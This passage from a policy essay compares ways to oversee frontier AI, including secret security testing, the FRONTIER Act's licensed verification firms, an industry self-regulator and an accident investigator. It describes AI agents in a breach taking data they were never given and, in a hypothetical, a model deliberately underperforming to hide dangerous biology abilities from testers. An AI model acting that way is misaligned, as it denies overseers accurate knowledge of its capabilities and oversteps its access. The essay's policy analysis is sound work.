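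The precedent supports her main point, but AI is harder to measure. An engineer chooses the length of an encryption key, whereas a developer may not know how well a model can hack until after training. The closest equivalent to key length is the computing power used in training. De Mooy would use that only as a first screen, because developers can stay just below the limit, get more ability from the same computation, or add abilities after the main training. Nvidia has already designed a product to stay below a published limit. When the United States restricted sales of fast AI chips to China in 2022, the company made a version that fell just below one of the limits, and officials tightened the rule a year later. Secret tests could catch models designed to avoid the public screen, but only if officials could also require testing of models below the limit.

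The two kinds of body could also work together as agencies do in export licensing. The Commerce Department issues most licences for technology with both civilian and military uses, but the departments of Defense, State and Energy can review applications and take a disagreement as far as the president. For AI, the developer would give the security testers access to the model, and the testers would tell the regulator their conclusion and how confident they are in it. A few of the regulator's staff would need security clearances to read the full results. The regulator would publish its decision but not the test questions.

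The regulator might still approve whatever the testers recommended. If the NSA reported that a model was too dangerous to release, a civilian official who had never designed such a test would find it hard to disagree, and the developer would have to appeal without seeing the evidence. A second team of cleared experts, like the outside assessors the Federation of American Scientists has proposed, would reduce this problem.

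### Oversight partly outside government

The FRONTIER Act already relies heavily on private assessors. A very large developer would hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a firm licensed by the Under Secretary to judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. The IVO could examine unredacted records, question staff and inspect systems. It would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months, and within a week if it concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary.

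Leicht sees outside evaluators as a way to limit the power of intelligence agencies. If these evaluators became better than the NSA at testing models, officials could no longer argue that only the security services had the necessary skills. The evaluators would also help civilian agencies that can't afford large technical teams.

But the developer would choose its IVO, and an IVO that wanted to keep a client would have a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to assess mortgage investments, and many of the top-rated ones failed. The bill would make IVOs disclose their funding, and they could lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to be unsafe. It would also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the risk of losing a licence would have to be the main deterrent to leniency.

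The work may also become harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that it was getting more difficult to understand why models do what they do. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, the first compulsory assessments might not begin until the middle of 2028, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO.

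An industry could instead police itself through a self-regulatory organisation. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, expected the Super Intelligence Force to encourage one for the six companies that signed the White House accord. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he compared such an organisation to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Clayton oversaw FINRA when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission.

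Nguyen thought nobody would trust the six companies to define safety by themselves. He expected the companies to measure whether AI could improve itself, what it could do in hacking, biology and chemistry, and whether people could control it. These abilities matter most for existential risk, but he considered the list too narrow. He wanted a national laboratory, such as Sandia, to represent the security agencies' concerns, and a technology policy organisation to represent civil society on issues such as child safety and privacy. Hospitals, banks and public-interest groups could become members, and could complain to a government overseer if the companies ignored them. Nguyen's plan would have the same body consider present harms and extreme risks, which the proposal would separate.

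FINRA has powers that an AI body would lack at first. Most firms that sell securities to the American public must belong to it by law, and it can fine them or expel them from the business. The White House accord is voluntary, so a developer that disliked a decision could leave. Nguyen expected the Force to consider whether the government needed enforcement powers to back the organisation. Six companies would also find it much easier to protect one another than FINRA's thousands of members would.

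A public investigator would instead find out why something went wrong. Leicht mentions the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. The NTSB can compel people to hand over evidence, but it can't regulate airlines or punish them. It publishes its findings and recommendations, and the aviation regulator decides whether to change the rules. Leicht would be even more enthusiastic about giving such powers to outside organisations.

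An investigator like this would have suited the Hugging Face case. METR depended on OpenAI's invitation, and California says its subpoena produced little useful evidence. American law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide mistakes. With the same protection, an AI investigator could obtain detailed records, brief security agencies on how an attack worked and publish the lessons for other laboratories. But it would usually arrive after the damage, so it would help against existential risk only if smaller failures came first and people learned from them.

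### One test result under four arrangements

Pathogens are a good test of these designs because even some people who doubt existential risk take pathogens seriously. One is Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked in the Trump White House in 2025. Replying to readers of his essay *Before Leviathan Wakes* on Hyperdimensional, he explained that he is sceptical of existential risk because researchers have made more progress in aligning AI with human intentions than many expected, because companies will limit what information their AI agents can reach, and because he thinks intelligence alone cannot solve every practical problem. The Hugging Face breach weakens his point about limiting access, since the agents took data that nobody had given them.

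Ball makes an exception for biology, where he finds it plausible that an AI could design a weapon capable of wiping out humanity. But he already supports strong biosecurity to prevent lesser catastrophes. On that view, a government doesn't need a separate body for existential risk if whoever guards against ordinary epidemics does the job well. One reader described the essay as proposing quasi-governmental organisations modelled on federal laboratories or science boards. If that is right, Ball's position is closer to outside oversight than to control by security agencies.

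Suppose that on a Monday a very large developer tests an unreleased model's knowledge of biology. The model gives substantial help with a dangerous virus, beyond anything in public sources. The testers also find that it deliberately gave poor answers in an earlier round to hide its abilities. The table assumes that a security body has gained the power to demand test results and stop a release, that the FRONTIER Act is fully in force as introduced, and that a regulator has strong powers under the system of public rules and secret tests. It also assumes that the industry body has only the voluntary support it could expect at first.

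| Arrangement | Who learns of it, and how soon | Who can stop the release | What the public is told | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original proposal | The security body, perhaps the same day; regulators would not | The security body | Probably nothing | Outsiders cannot check its judgement |
| The FRONTIER Act | Commerce and participating state attorneys general, by Thursday if the deception counts as an incident; otherwise perhaps months later | The Secretary of Commerce | Any final order, with redactions; a provisional order can stay private | The safeguards fail if one politician refuses to act |
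| Public rules and secret tests | The regulator, by a published deadline, and then the security testers | The regulator | That it restricted the model, and broadly why | The regulator may be unable to question a secret result |
| An industry body and an investigator | The industry body and its partner laboratory, if the developer follows the agreed procedure | Only the developer | Whatever the companies agree to disclose; the investigator reports only after an accident | Nobody can make the developer wait |

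The Thursday deadline under the FRONTIER Act depends on why the developer ran the test. The bill excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior", so that companies don't have to report every experiment that succeeds in making a model lie. Here the testers were asking about biology, so the deception would probably count if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If they had been testing whether the model would lie, the developer would not have to report the same behaviour as an incident.

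The help with the virus would not count as an incident either, because nobody had yet stolen the model, lost control of it or suffered catastrophic harm. If the developer was using the model internally, it could leave the finding for its next quarterly summary. An IVO might notice sooner and alert the Secretary. The developer would also have to publish its risk assessment by the time it released the model, but that could be too late to prevent misuse. Congress could close this gap by adding dangerous test results to the list of incidents.

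Deception is also a problem for secret tests. A model that hid its knowledge from the developer might hide it from government testers too, so a reassuring result would mean little unless the testers could examine the model's internal workings and training records, which the developer holds. De Mooy's time limit could then expire before the testers knew whether to trust their results. Her list of outcomes would let the regulator delay further, but only for a fixed period.

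The original proposal would probably bring the fastest response to the virus, because a security body with the right powers could stop the release that afternoon. Its effect on the regulators' work is harder to judge. Suppose a consumer agency had tested the same model and found that it never encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. The discovery that the model could fake its answers would cast doubt on that result too. If the security body kept the discovery secret, the agency would go on trusting its test. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state attorney general who received the incident report could ask for the test to be repeated.
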